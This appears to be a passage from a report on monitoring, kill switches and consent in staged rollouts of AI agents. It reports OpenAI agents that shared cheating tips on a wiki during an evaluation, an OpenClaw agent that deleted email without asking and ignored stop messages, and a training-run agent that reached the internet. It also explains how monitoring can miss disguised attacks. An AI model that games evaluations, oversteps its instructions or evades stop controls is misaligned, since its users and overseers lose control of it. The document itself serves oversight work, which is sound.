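Anthropic built Clio to find patterns across users without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters and drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

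In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the five million trajectories in the example would cost about $2,400 a week, though trajectories are longer than most chats.

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after it first released a model that could operate a computer, in October 2024, because it knew it couldn't foresee every misuse of the new ability. Such a system is well suited to a staged rollout, when nobody yet knows which guardrail metrics to choose.

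However, the version of Clio that Anthropic uses to catch abuse protects privacy less than its research version. In safety work, Anthropic keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. It is especially hard to apply a minimum cluster size in a canary, because fewer users produce fewer conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. A kind of abuse that would produce 4,000 conversations among all users would produce about 40 in a 1% canary, so Clio would drop the cluster if the minimum were 50.

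Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. It also analyses only conversations, not their consequences. Anthropic faced this last limit when it grouped its customers' tool calls in 2026. The riskiest cluster appeared to involve secretly building software to steal access keys. Anthropic suspected that many such calls were tests, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had taken place. A company can use clusters to decide where to look, but it needs the trajectory and the final state to find out what happened.

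### How much does the monitoring miss?

A company can measure its detection rate by planting harmless test attacks in the partial release. Staff set up accounts with invented mail and files, then have the agent in some of them do something that would be harmful in a real account, such as sending a fake contract to an address the company controls. Alert reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are fake. Before deciding whether to widen the release, the company counts how many of the planted cases the reviewers found.

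Suppose they find 120 of 200, a detection rate of 60%. During the same week, the monitoring raises no alerts about the 100,000 real users. If *p* is the chance of harm in one user-week and *d* is the detection rate, the chance that a user-week produces an alert about real harm is *d* × *p*. The rule of three then limits *d* × *p* to 3 in 100,000, so

*p* ≈ 3 / (*d* × *n*) = 3 / (0.6 × 100,000)

The upper bound on the harm is therefore about 5 per 100,000 user-weeks, not 3. For 10 million users, that raises the bound from 300 cases a week to about 500. If the monitoring had found only 20 of the planted cases, the bound would be 30 per 100,000. If it had found none, the detection rate might be zero, and the absence of alerts would put no limit on the harm.

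The detection rate is an estimate. With 200 independent cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%, and the lower figure raises the bound to 5.7 per 100,000. But if the 200 cases are copies of ten attacks, they provide little more information than ten cases would. If the monitoring detected six of the ten, the true rate could be as low as 26%, which raises the bound to about 11 per 100,000.

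The calculation works only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. Perhaps half of the 200 were crude and the monitoring found 95 of those, while the other half were carefully disguised and it found 25. The average is still 60%. If all the real attackers disguise their work, the relevant detection rate is 25%, and the bound rises to 12 per 100,000. It is safer to report a separate rate for each kind of attack and to base the decision on the lowest rate among the kinds that seem realistic. Even a correct bound covers only the week of the canary, because attackers may be waiting for more users. The bound is a better guide to future accidents if they happen at a steady rate, so the company should also plant ordinary mistakes, such as a duplicate payment.

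Monitoring is harder to test when the agent is good at resisting planted instructions, because an instruction the agent ignores tests only the agent. If the agent obeys 2% of them, the company would need 10,000 attempts to produce 200 successful attacks. Staff may have to carry out the harmful steps themselves through the test account, though the resulting sequence of actions might look different from a hijacked agent's.

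Companies can also use real conversations to look for gaps in their monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues asked a model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with alerts from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for extremely violent and sexual novels, but only 31% in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. These are not quite detection rates, because some of the conversations may have been acceptable and Claude may have refused others. A company could still use results like these to decide which kinds of abuse to plant first in its tests.

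### Reports from people

Planted attacks test the monitoring only against methods the company has already thought of. The company can look for others by hiring a red team to attack the live canary, using the red team's own accounts and invented data. The live product has settings, tools and connections that a laboratory copy may lack. If only a few people at the company know about the exercise, the company also learns how quickly everyone else notices and responds.

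A bug bounty extends the search for flaws to people the company would never have hired. Outside researchers found both EchoLeak and the malicious code in Amazon Q. Meta pays researchers who report flaws in Muse, but it opened the bounty to everyone only at the public launch. A bounty helps a staged rollout more if researchers get access while a flaw can still harm only a few users.

Users notice problems that monitoring isn't set up to detect. Huo and colleagues recommend attaching each user report to the trajectory it concerns, so that engineers can see what the agent did, and ranking reports by frequency and business impact. The company could also let users rate how severe the harm was, as Microsoft did after the Windows file deletions.

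User reports provide a second estimate of the detection rate. If users report 20 harmful events and monitoring had already found 12 of them, its detection rate is about 60%. If monitoring found 30 events altogether, there were probably about 50 in total, including about 12 that neither users nor monitoring found. The method assumes that users and monitoring find events independently. But obvious mistakes are easy for both to find, so the true detection rate is probably lower.

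Users who don't write a report may still interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, so a sudden rise in interruptions may be an early warning of a problem. But people with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of the time, and more experienced users about 9% of the time. During a long canary, the rate could rise just because people are learning to supervise the agent. The company should compare canary users with equally experienced users of the old version.

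Staff reports help only if they reach someone who can act on them. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki (Stanciuc, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, 2026). The agents were in an internal evaluation, not a product rollout, and used the wiki to share tips on cheating. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Less than two weeks after the Reuters story, the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

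The wiki also shows why bystanders need a way to report problems. The agents made about 250 edits a day on a site that hardly anyone used, so anyone maintaining it could have noticed a problem. But a stranger has no obvious way to find out whose agents are responsible or whom to tell. An inbox agent could add a link to each email it sends, with a code that lets the company find the right trajectory without revealing anything about the user to the recipient. On websites, the agent could identify its maker and give a contact address. The company will need people to sort the reports, because some will be spam or complaints about unwelcome but harmless messages.

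### How long should a company keep the logs?

Huo and colleagues recommend keeping trajectories for at least as long as the rollout lasts. That is a sensible minimum, but a company may discover a flaw much later. When Google discovered a flaw in Google+, most of the relevant logs were already gone.

The privacy argument for deleting logs is also strong. An inbox agent's log attracts thieves and exposes messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. A curious employee could read them, and a court could order the company to hand them over. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Some customers insist on no logs. Anthropic excludes some organisations with no-logging agreements from Clio's safety analysis, so abuse may be hardest to find among the customers with the most sensitive data.

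A company can reduce this conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different lengths of time. It might delete the text of emails after 30 days but keep the versions, tool names, times, permissions and approvals for a year. It could also replace each recipient's address with a scrambled code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If the company later learns an attacker's address, it can scramble that address the same way and search for matches, which would identify the affected accounts but not what the agent sent. The remaining data would still be sensitive, because it could show that somebody wrote to the same recipient every night.

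Qi and colleagues suggest removing personal details from logs. That helps, but a prompt injection can be in the same text as those details, so careless redaction could remove evidence of the attack. I would delete most text early and keep complete trajectories only for suspicious cases and a small random sample of canary runs.

### Which incidents must a company report?

The main AI laws on incident reporting in California, New York and the EU deal with severe harm. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for the two US laws. These were the rules in December 2026:

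| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, and sooner for the gravest | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain products |

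SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the authorities.

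The EU has two sets of rules. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, and makers of the most powerful of these models must meet the reporting duty in the table. The European Commission gained powers to supervise model makers a year later, according to The Brussels Times's *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, also accept fixed deadlines. Nolan gives the deadlines as two days for the most severe incidents and 15 days for other serious ones, but she attributes them to the Act.

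The other EU rules require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their use and report serious incidents. They were due to apply from August 2026, but were postponed by an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates and lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields the rules cover. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore count as high-risk, while one that only answers a user's mail normally wouldn't.

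The amendment will also make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many agents fit that description, including dots and Claude in Chrome.

The wiki incident probably falls outside most of these rules. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and there was no obvious serious harm to property or breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI reported it to the Commission anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, writes that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the case doesn't clearly fit either. In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog,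 told Nolan that existing transparency laws wouldn't cover such events.

Most of the inbox agent's failures would also fall outside these AI laws, because a duplicate payment, a deleted message or an unwanted subscription isn't a catastrophe, even if it happens to thousands of people. Other laws cover some failures. If the agent sends a user's contract or bank balance to a stranger, the company responsible for the data generally has to tell a regulator within 72 hours under EU data protection law, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. No similar reporting rule applies if the agent only buys the wrong thing.

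Voluntary reports fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports, set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models misbehave. Researchers can learn from these reports, but OpenAI wrote the rules and can change them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response.

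A staged rollout that works well will produce mostly near misses. The AI Act doesn't mention these, but Hennis notes that the code of practice does. Companies that signed the code must reassess their safety rules if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. However, the code requires them to report only serious incidents, so a company that stops a dangerous agent at the canary stage may not have to tell anyone.

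## When does a kill switch work on an agent?

A company that finds a dangerous fault at the canary stage still has to stop the agent, and it can do so in several ways. It can turn the feature off for new sessions, halt sessions that are already running, or revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens that let it into other services. It can also cap in advance how much the agent may do or spend. Afterwards, it can try to reverse what the agent did. People call several of these a kill switch, but they stop different things:

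| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning the feature off for new sessions | New tasks | Tasks that are already running |
| Halting running sessions | The agent's next decision | Programs it has started and orders it has placed |
| Revoking credentials | Further use of the mailbox, files or payment card | Payments and deliveries that are already under way |
| Capping actions or spending | Anything above the cap | Harm below the cap |
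| Reversing actions | Some of the lasting effects | Whatever nobody can undo |

The first control is the ordinary feature flag. It isn't enough for an always-on agent, which may have started its only session weeks ago.

Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the agent keeps running, because the mail service will refuse its requests. But it can hinder the clean-up, since somebody may need access to the same mailbox to cancel an order. The company should keep separate credentials for its repair staff.

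A spending cap is the only one of the five that limits harm before anyone notices a problem. If 10,000 canary users each let the agent spend up to $50 a week, it can't waste more than $500,000 a week in total, even if the monitoring detects nothing. With 10 million users, the same personal cap would allow $500 million, so the company also needs a cap on the total. Spending caps do little against other harms, such as an agent leaking a contract by email, because sending the email costs nothing.

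The agent's maker may not control all five. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), points out that shutdown mechanisms exist at many levels, from chips to networks, and that the organisation able to use one may not be the technology's developer or owner. For an inbox agent, the model's developer can stop the model from producing output, the mail provider can block access, and the bank can block the card. The maker needs to know whom to call at each organisation.

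### An agent stopped halfway

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy an office chair. The agent submits the order, and the company halts the agent before the shop's confirmation arrives. The shop may have charged the card, but the agent has no record of a completed purchase. If the company restarts the agent from its last saved step, the agent may order a second chair. Engineers can prevent this by giving each purchase a unique number and sending the same number with every attempt, if the shop's software recognises and ignores repeats.

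Stopping a file migration partway can leave a bigger mess. Suppose the agent is moving 1,000 contracts to a new storage service by copying each file and then deleting the original. The company stops it after 400. Employees now have to look in two places, and old links to the 400 moved contracts no longer work. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the originals, but without any changes people have made this morning in the new location.

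Reinstalling the agent's previous version doesn't help in either case. Rollback "cannot reverse irreversible external actions", according to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Restoring the software can also fail. In the tests *Governed Capability Evolution* ran on a simulated robot, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where the robot's behaviour drifted after an upgrade. The paper proposes checking before each upgrade that rollback and safe stopping will still work afterwards.

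The company can often take a compensating step, a new action that offsets an earlier one. It can return the chair, cancel the delivery or write to the supplier to correct a date. But the shop may charge for the return, and the supplier may have already turned away another customer to keep Thursday free. If the agent sent a confidential file to a competitor, the company can ask the competitor to delete it but can't make anyone forget what they read.

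A better approach is to design the task so that stopping the agent does less damage. The migration agent could copy all 1,000 files, check the copies, and delete the originals a month later. If the company stopped it halfway through copying, every original would still be in place. The inbox agent could hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes. If the company took 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, it could cancel the emails from the last ten minutes, but those from the first five would already have gone. The agent could let the user send urgent emails sooner.

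### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The most expensive example of a failed stop comes from the stock market. Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order system bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

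Knight was preparing for a new trading programme that would begin that day. From 27 July it installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once turned Power Peg on, so the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

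Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. When the old code started up seven years later, it kept sending trades for customers' orders even after it had filled them. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

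Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse because orders still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight rolled back the code when it needed to stop sending orders. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

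An automatic limit would have acted much sooner. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion too much of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion too much of others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

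Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved prices, so some other investors bought or sold on worse terms than they otherwise would have, and some on better terms. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a rule on controlling access to the market.

An agent's maker could repeat Knight's mistake if two versions of its agent read the same setting differently. In an emergency, blocking the agent's outside actions first and looking for the cause afterwards is safer, because restoring an old version may cause another problem.

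### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, caused an outage by using its kill switch. According to the account it published that day (Cloudflare, 2025), it was gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall inspect more data, to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the increase. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off.

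They did this with a kill switch that Cloudflare had used several times to disable malfunctioning firewall rules, and they followed the standard procedure. But nobody had used it on a rule that runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the further set, but because of a mistake that had been in the code for years, another part of the program then looked for the missing results and failed.

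Unlike the firewall change, the kill switch acted on Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. Websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled returned errors for about 25 minutes. Automatic alerts came within three minutes, but engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. The reversal then reached every server in a minute.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Because a kill switch has to work quickly everywhere, a faulty one can cause widespread damage before anyone can stop it. Slowing it down would make it less useful in an emergency, but Cloudflare was only turning off an unneeded testing tool and could have done that in stages. For urgent cases, a company can rehearse on a few machines with every kind of rule or tool that the switch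 might have to disable.

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a change that spread to its whole network at once. It had begun work on releasing such changes gradually but hadn't finished by December. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages.

### "I couldn't stop it from my phone"

Unlike those two systems, an AI agent converses with its operator, so the operator can send it a message telling it to stop. Such a message doesn't always work as a kill switch, as Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, found in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer, to sort her email and to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking.

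Yue sent the agent several messages from her phone. Screenshots posted by Willison (2026) show that it kept running commands, including one to move almost everything older than 15 February to the trash. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. She ended all the agent's processes there, as she later told it in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

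Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says it tried to delete them. Mail services usually keep deleted messages in the trash for some time, so the director may have been able to recover many of them, though that safeguard would have come from the mail service rather than the agent.

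Yue had first tested the agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She believes that her real inbox contained so much text that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue. Her instruction to ask first was lost in the process. On that account, the practice inbox served as a canary test but was too small to reveal the fault.

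The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise offers little protection because compaction could remove it, just as it removed the original instruction. The approval rule should be in the software that operates the mail tools, so that the software can refuse to delete anything until the user presses a button. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* also recommends fixed checks for such limits, and warns against relying only on a trained classifier where a violation would be unacceptable.

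The stop control should be independent of the agent for the same reason. A stop button on the user's phone could make the mail service reject the agent's requests, whatever the model was doing. Users need one because they may notice a problem in their own inbox long before the company does. The button should be easy to find and should work even if the chat window fails.

### Thirty-five seconds from the order

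OpenAI has built an independent control of this kind, a central system called Control Room, which it described in November 2026. The system tracks research jobs that use OpenAI's models, including training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. When a monitoring system decides that a job should stop, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to reduce it. If Control Room breaks down or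 someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. After its 2025 cloud outage, Google chose instead to let requests through when its quota checks fail.

This design doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the refusal happens only when the job next requests output, so a program the agent has already started could keep running. The company needs another control for that program, such as shutting down the machine or blocking its network connection.

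Thirty-five seconds is quick for one research job but could be long for a popular product. If 100,000 inbox agents each took one outside action a minute, they would take about 58,000 more actions in those 35 seconds. OpenAI's figure applies to research, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has separate arrangements for taking customer services offline.

A kill switch also works only once a person or an automatic monitor decides to use it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet on 20 September 2026. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch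 would have made little difference if people had still taken two hours to use it. OpenAI's monitoring now automatically stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

A company should therefore judge a kill switch by the time between the first harmful action and the last. In the September incident, that was presumably more than two and a half hours.

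### What do the rules for trading programs require?

Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated systems for longer than AI regulators have. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for an order, according to the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

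The rule covers only "unexecuted" orders, so this switch can't cancel a trade that has gone through. At Knight, it would have left the firm with every share it had already bought.

Rule 15c3-5, the US rule that Knight broke, requires brokers to act earlier, with controls reasonably designed to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The limits must apply to the whole firm and to each customer, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

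The maker of an inbox agent could adopt both approaches. It could keep a list of all pending emails, payments and bookings, each labeled with the user and the agent's version, so that it could cancel everything from a faulty version at once. It could also block duplicate payments of an invoice and cap its agents' total hourly spending. The comparison has limits, because a trading firm can define an erroneous order fairly precisely by price and size, while an email that agrees to the wrong Thursday looks much like a correct one.

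The EU AI Act also has a stop requirement, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and requires no spending cap. Its mention of a safe state is useful because an agent may need to take a few more steps before it can stop safely. For example, an agent that has copied a file but not yet checked the copy should keep the original, and one that has paid for a chair should at least record the order number before stopping.

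Recent American proposals deal with larger dangers. Stan reports that one bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system, while another would leave control of the switch to the companies. In September, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Regular checks would be sensible for product features too, but shutting down an entire model is far too drastic a response to a small mistake by an agent, such as ordering the wrong chair.

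### Who decides, and what if they are wrong?

A company also needs to answer Frazier's questions internally. At any hour, one named person should have the authority to stop the agent without first asking the team whose launch would suffer. That person needs a deputy, instructions on which switch to use first, and the phone numbers of the mail providers and payment companies involved.

Some stops are too urgent to wait for a person. Knight would have needed to act within a second to stay within its own limit. Automatic triggers suit measurements with a clear threshold, such as total spending or the number of emails sent in a minute. After the stop, a person can investigate and decide whether to restart the agent.

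Automatic stops are sometimes triggered by false alarms. If a monitor checks the agent once a minute and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the company will stop its agent needlessly about once a week. Requiring two alarms in a row would make needless stops much rarer if false alarms were independent, but it would also allow an extra minute of harm in a real emergency. False alarms may not be independent, because a holiday sale that pushes spending over the threshold at 9:00 will probably still do so at 9:01.

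The more it costs to stop an agent, the surer a company should be that something is wrong before stopping it. Suppose a suspected payment fault, if real, would cost users $1 million in the next hour. Pausing payments for that hour would cost $20,000 in delays and complaints, while stopping the whole agent would cost $500,000. On average, pausing payments saves money if the chance that the fault is real is above 2%, while stopping the whole agent saves money only if that chance is above 50%. A company with separate switches for payments, email and files can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one with a single switch. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly advise looking for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident.

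Teams need to practise using every kill switch. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends practising rollback every three months and aiming to restore an agent's earlier behaviour in under five minutes. It also recommends returning to a version the team has marked as good rather than the most recent one, which may be only an hour old and unproven. This is a vendor's advice to its customers, without published evidence for the specific numbers, but the advice fits what happened at Knight and Cloudflare.

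The partial release is a good time for such a drill, because fewer people depend on the agent. The company could run 1,000 test agents on real tasks with invented data, order a halt at a random moment, and count the actions that follow. Even if all 1,000 stop in time, the failure rate could still be up to 0.3% by the rule of three, or 30,000 agents if 10 million users each run one. The drill also has to include agents in the middle of a payment or a long file transfer, because a switch can fail in a situation where it hasn't been tested. Cloudflare's had worked every time until engineers used it on a new kind of rule.

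Stopping an agent can also hurt people who rely on it. Someone who uses it to pay rent or reorder medicine may not notice for days that it has stopped. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt their daily work. The agent's maker can help by sending each user a list of unfinished tasks, most urgent first, through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent. It could also stop the agent from sending messages or making payments but still let it read information and remind users of tasks.

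Restarting agents needs as much care as stopping them. If 10 million agents restart at the same moment and work through a day's unanswered mail, they may overload the services they use, as Google's restarting servers overloaded a database in 2025. Their plans may also be out of date. An agent that was about to accept Thursday's delivery has to check the mailbox and calendar again, because the user may have already answered the supplier.

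## Who has to agree to a partial release?

The company that makes an agent can decide alone when to launch, widen, stop and restart it. But the agent works in other people's accounts, spends their money and reads what their friends write to them, so some of those people ought to have a say. New users often get only a setup screen with a "Continue" button, and one press can stand for four separate agreements:

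| Agreement | Question for the user of an inbox agent | What should still work after a "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To use an unfinished feature | Will you accept more mistakes than in a finished product? | The ordinary mailbox |
| To grant a permission | May the agent read your calendar? | Every task that doesn't need the calendar |
| To take part in an experiment | May the company pick your version at random and compare your results with other people's? | The standard version |
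| To have data reviewed | May the company's staff read what the agent did in your mailbox? | The agent, with automatic checks only |

People can reasonably answer these questions differently. Someone might be willing to try an unfinished agent and let it use the calendar, but not want an engineer to read the mail it handled. If a single button covers every question, that person has to accept everything or go without the agent. The supplier who wrote to the user is not asked for consent.

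The agreements can also overlap. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse has internal instructions to work out which reminders influence its user. The instructions include the example of a user who "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". An agent that tries different nudges and records which ones work is arguably experimenting on its user, even if no researcher designed the experiment. Meta told TIME that it removes identifying details from such lessons and uses them to improve the product, so the fourth agreement also applies.

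### Facebook's experiment on users' moods

The dispute over the third agreement predates AI agents. For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between users. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and control groups had posts removed at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

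Facebook did not ask these people whether they wanted to take part. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's general data policy when they opened an account. After a public outcry, the journal published an editorial expression of concern. The journal accepted that a private company did not have to follow the US rules for federally funded research, but said that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

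The tiny effect is only a partial defence, because Facebook couldn't be sure beforehand that it would be tiny. The effect was also an average, and some of the nearly 700,000 people were presumably already depressed.

A better defence is that Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody had asked them about that either. Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants for *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), and showed that people often judge experiments more harshly than the policies being compared. In one scenario, a hospital can remind doctors of safety steps by printing them on their badges or on posters. Participants mostly accepted either policy for every patient, but many objected to a randomised comparison of the two. Without a comparison, the hospital may never learn which policy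 prevents more infections.

Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found that people object to a company's experiment no more than they object to the worst version it tests, judged on its own. On this view, Facebook's critics mainly objected to a feed with the cheerful posts removed, and would have objected just as much if everyone had received it.

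Both findings suggest that the company should ask whether users would accept each version if everybody got it. Users would readily accept either of two layouts for the inbox agent's daily summary, so a general notice about experiments seems enough. Many would reject a version that sends replies without approval, so the company should ask each person for specific consent before giving them that version.

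Describing an experiment in detail can change how people behave in it. A company can avoid this by asking for general permission in advance and promising that no experiment will affect certain things, such as spending limits. It can then randomly assign versions to those who agree. If 10% of 10 million users volunteer, the company can compare two groups of 500,000. The comparison is fair even though volunteers may differ from other users.

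### A checkbox that people misread

An opt-in can also fail when people don't understand what they are choosing. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make a shared conversation appear in search engines. Users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a separate box, but Fast Company still found nearly 4,500 shared chats through Google, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment and said it had created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident.

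Some people probably thought the box would only help friends open the link. A count of ticked boxes would have made the feature look popular without revealing this misunderstanding. OpenAI could have asked the first few hundred people who ticked it, "Who can find this chat now?" If a third had answered wrongly, the company would have known to rewrite the screen before more people saw it.

OpenAI could remove the checkbox immediately, but it had to ask search engines to drop pages they had already listed, and it couldn't delete copies that strangers had saved. Revoking an agent's permissions has the same limits.

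### How did Muse reach messages in Signal?

Permissions caused the longest public argument about any of these agents. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, its *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised that each person "decides how much access it gets". Users choose which apps to connect through a tool called Connector.

Inc. magazine columnist Jason Aten made the first complaint within weeks. He said Muse had read private messages on his Mac even though he had not turned on Full Disk Access, the setting that lets a program read everything on the machine. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that Muse could read Apple's Messages app only if the user enabled both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector, according to Nellis (2026), in *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Nobody has publicly established who was right.

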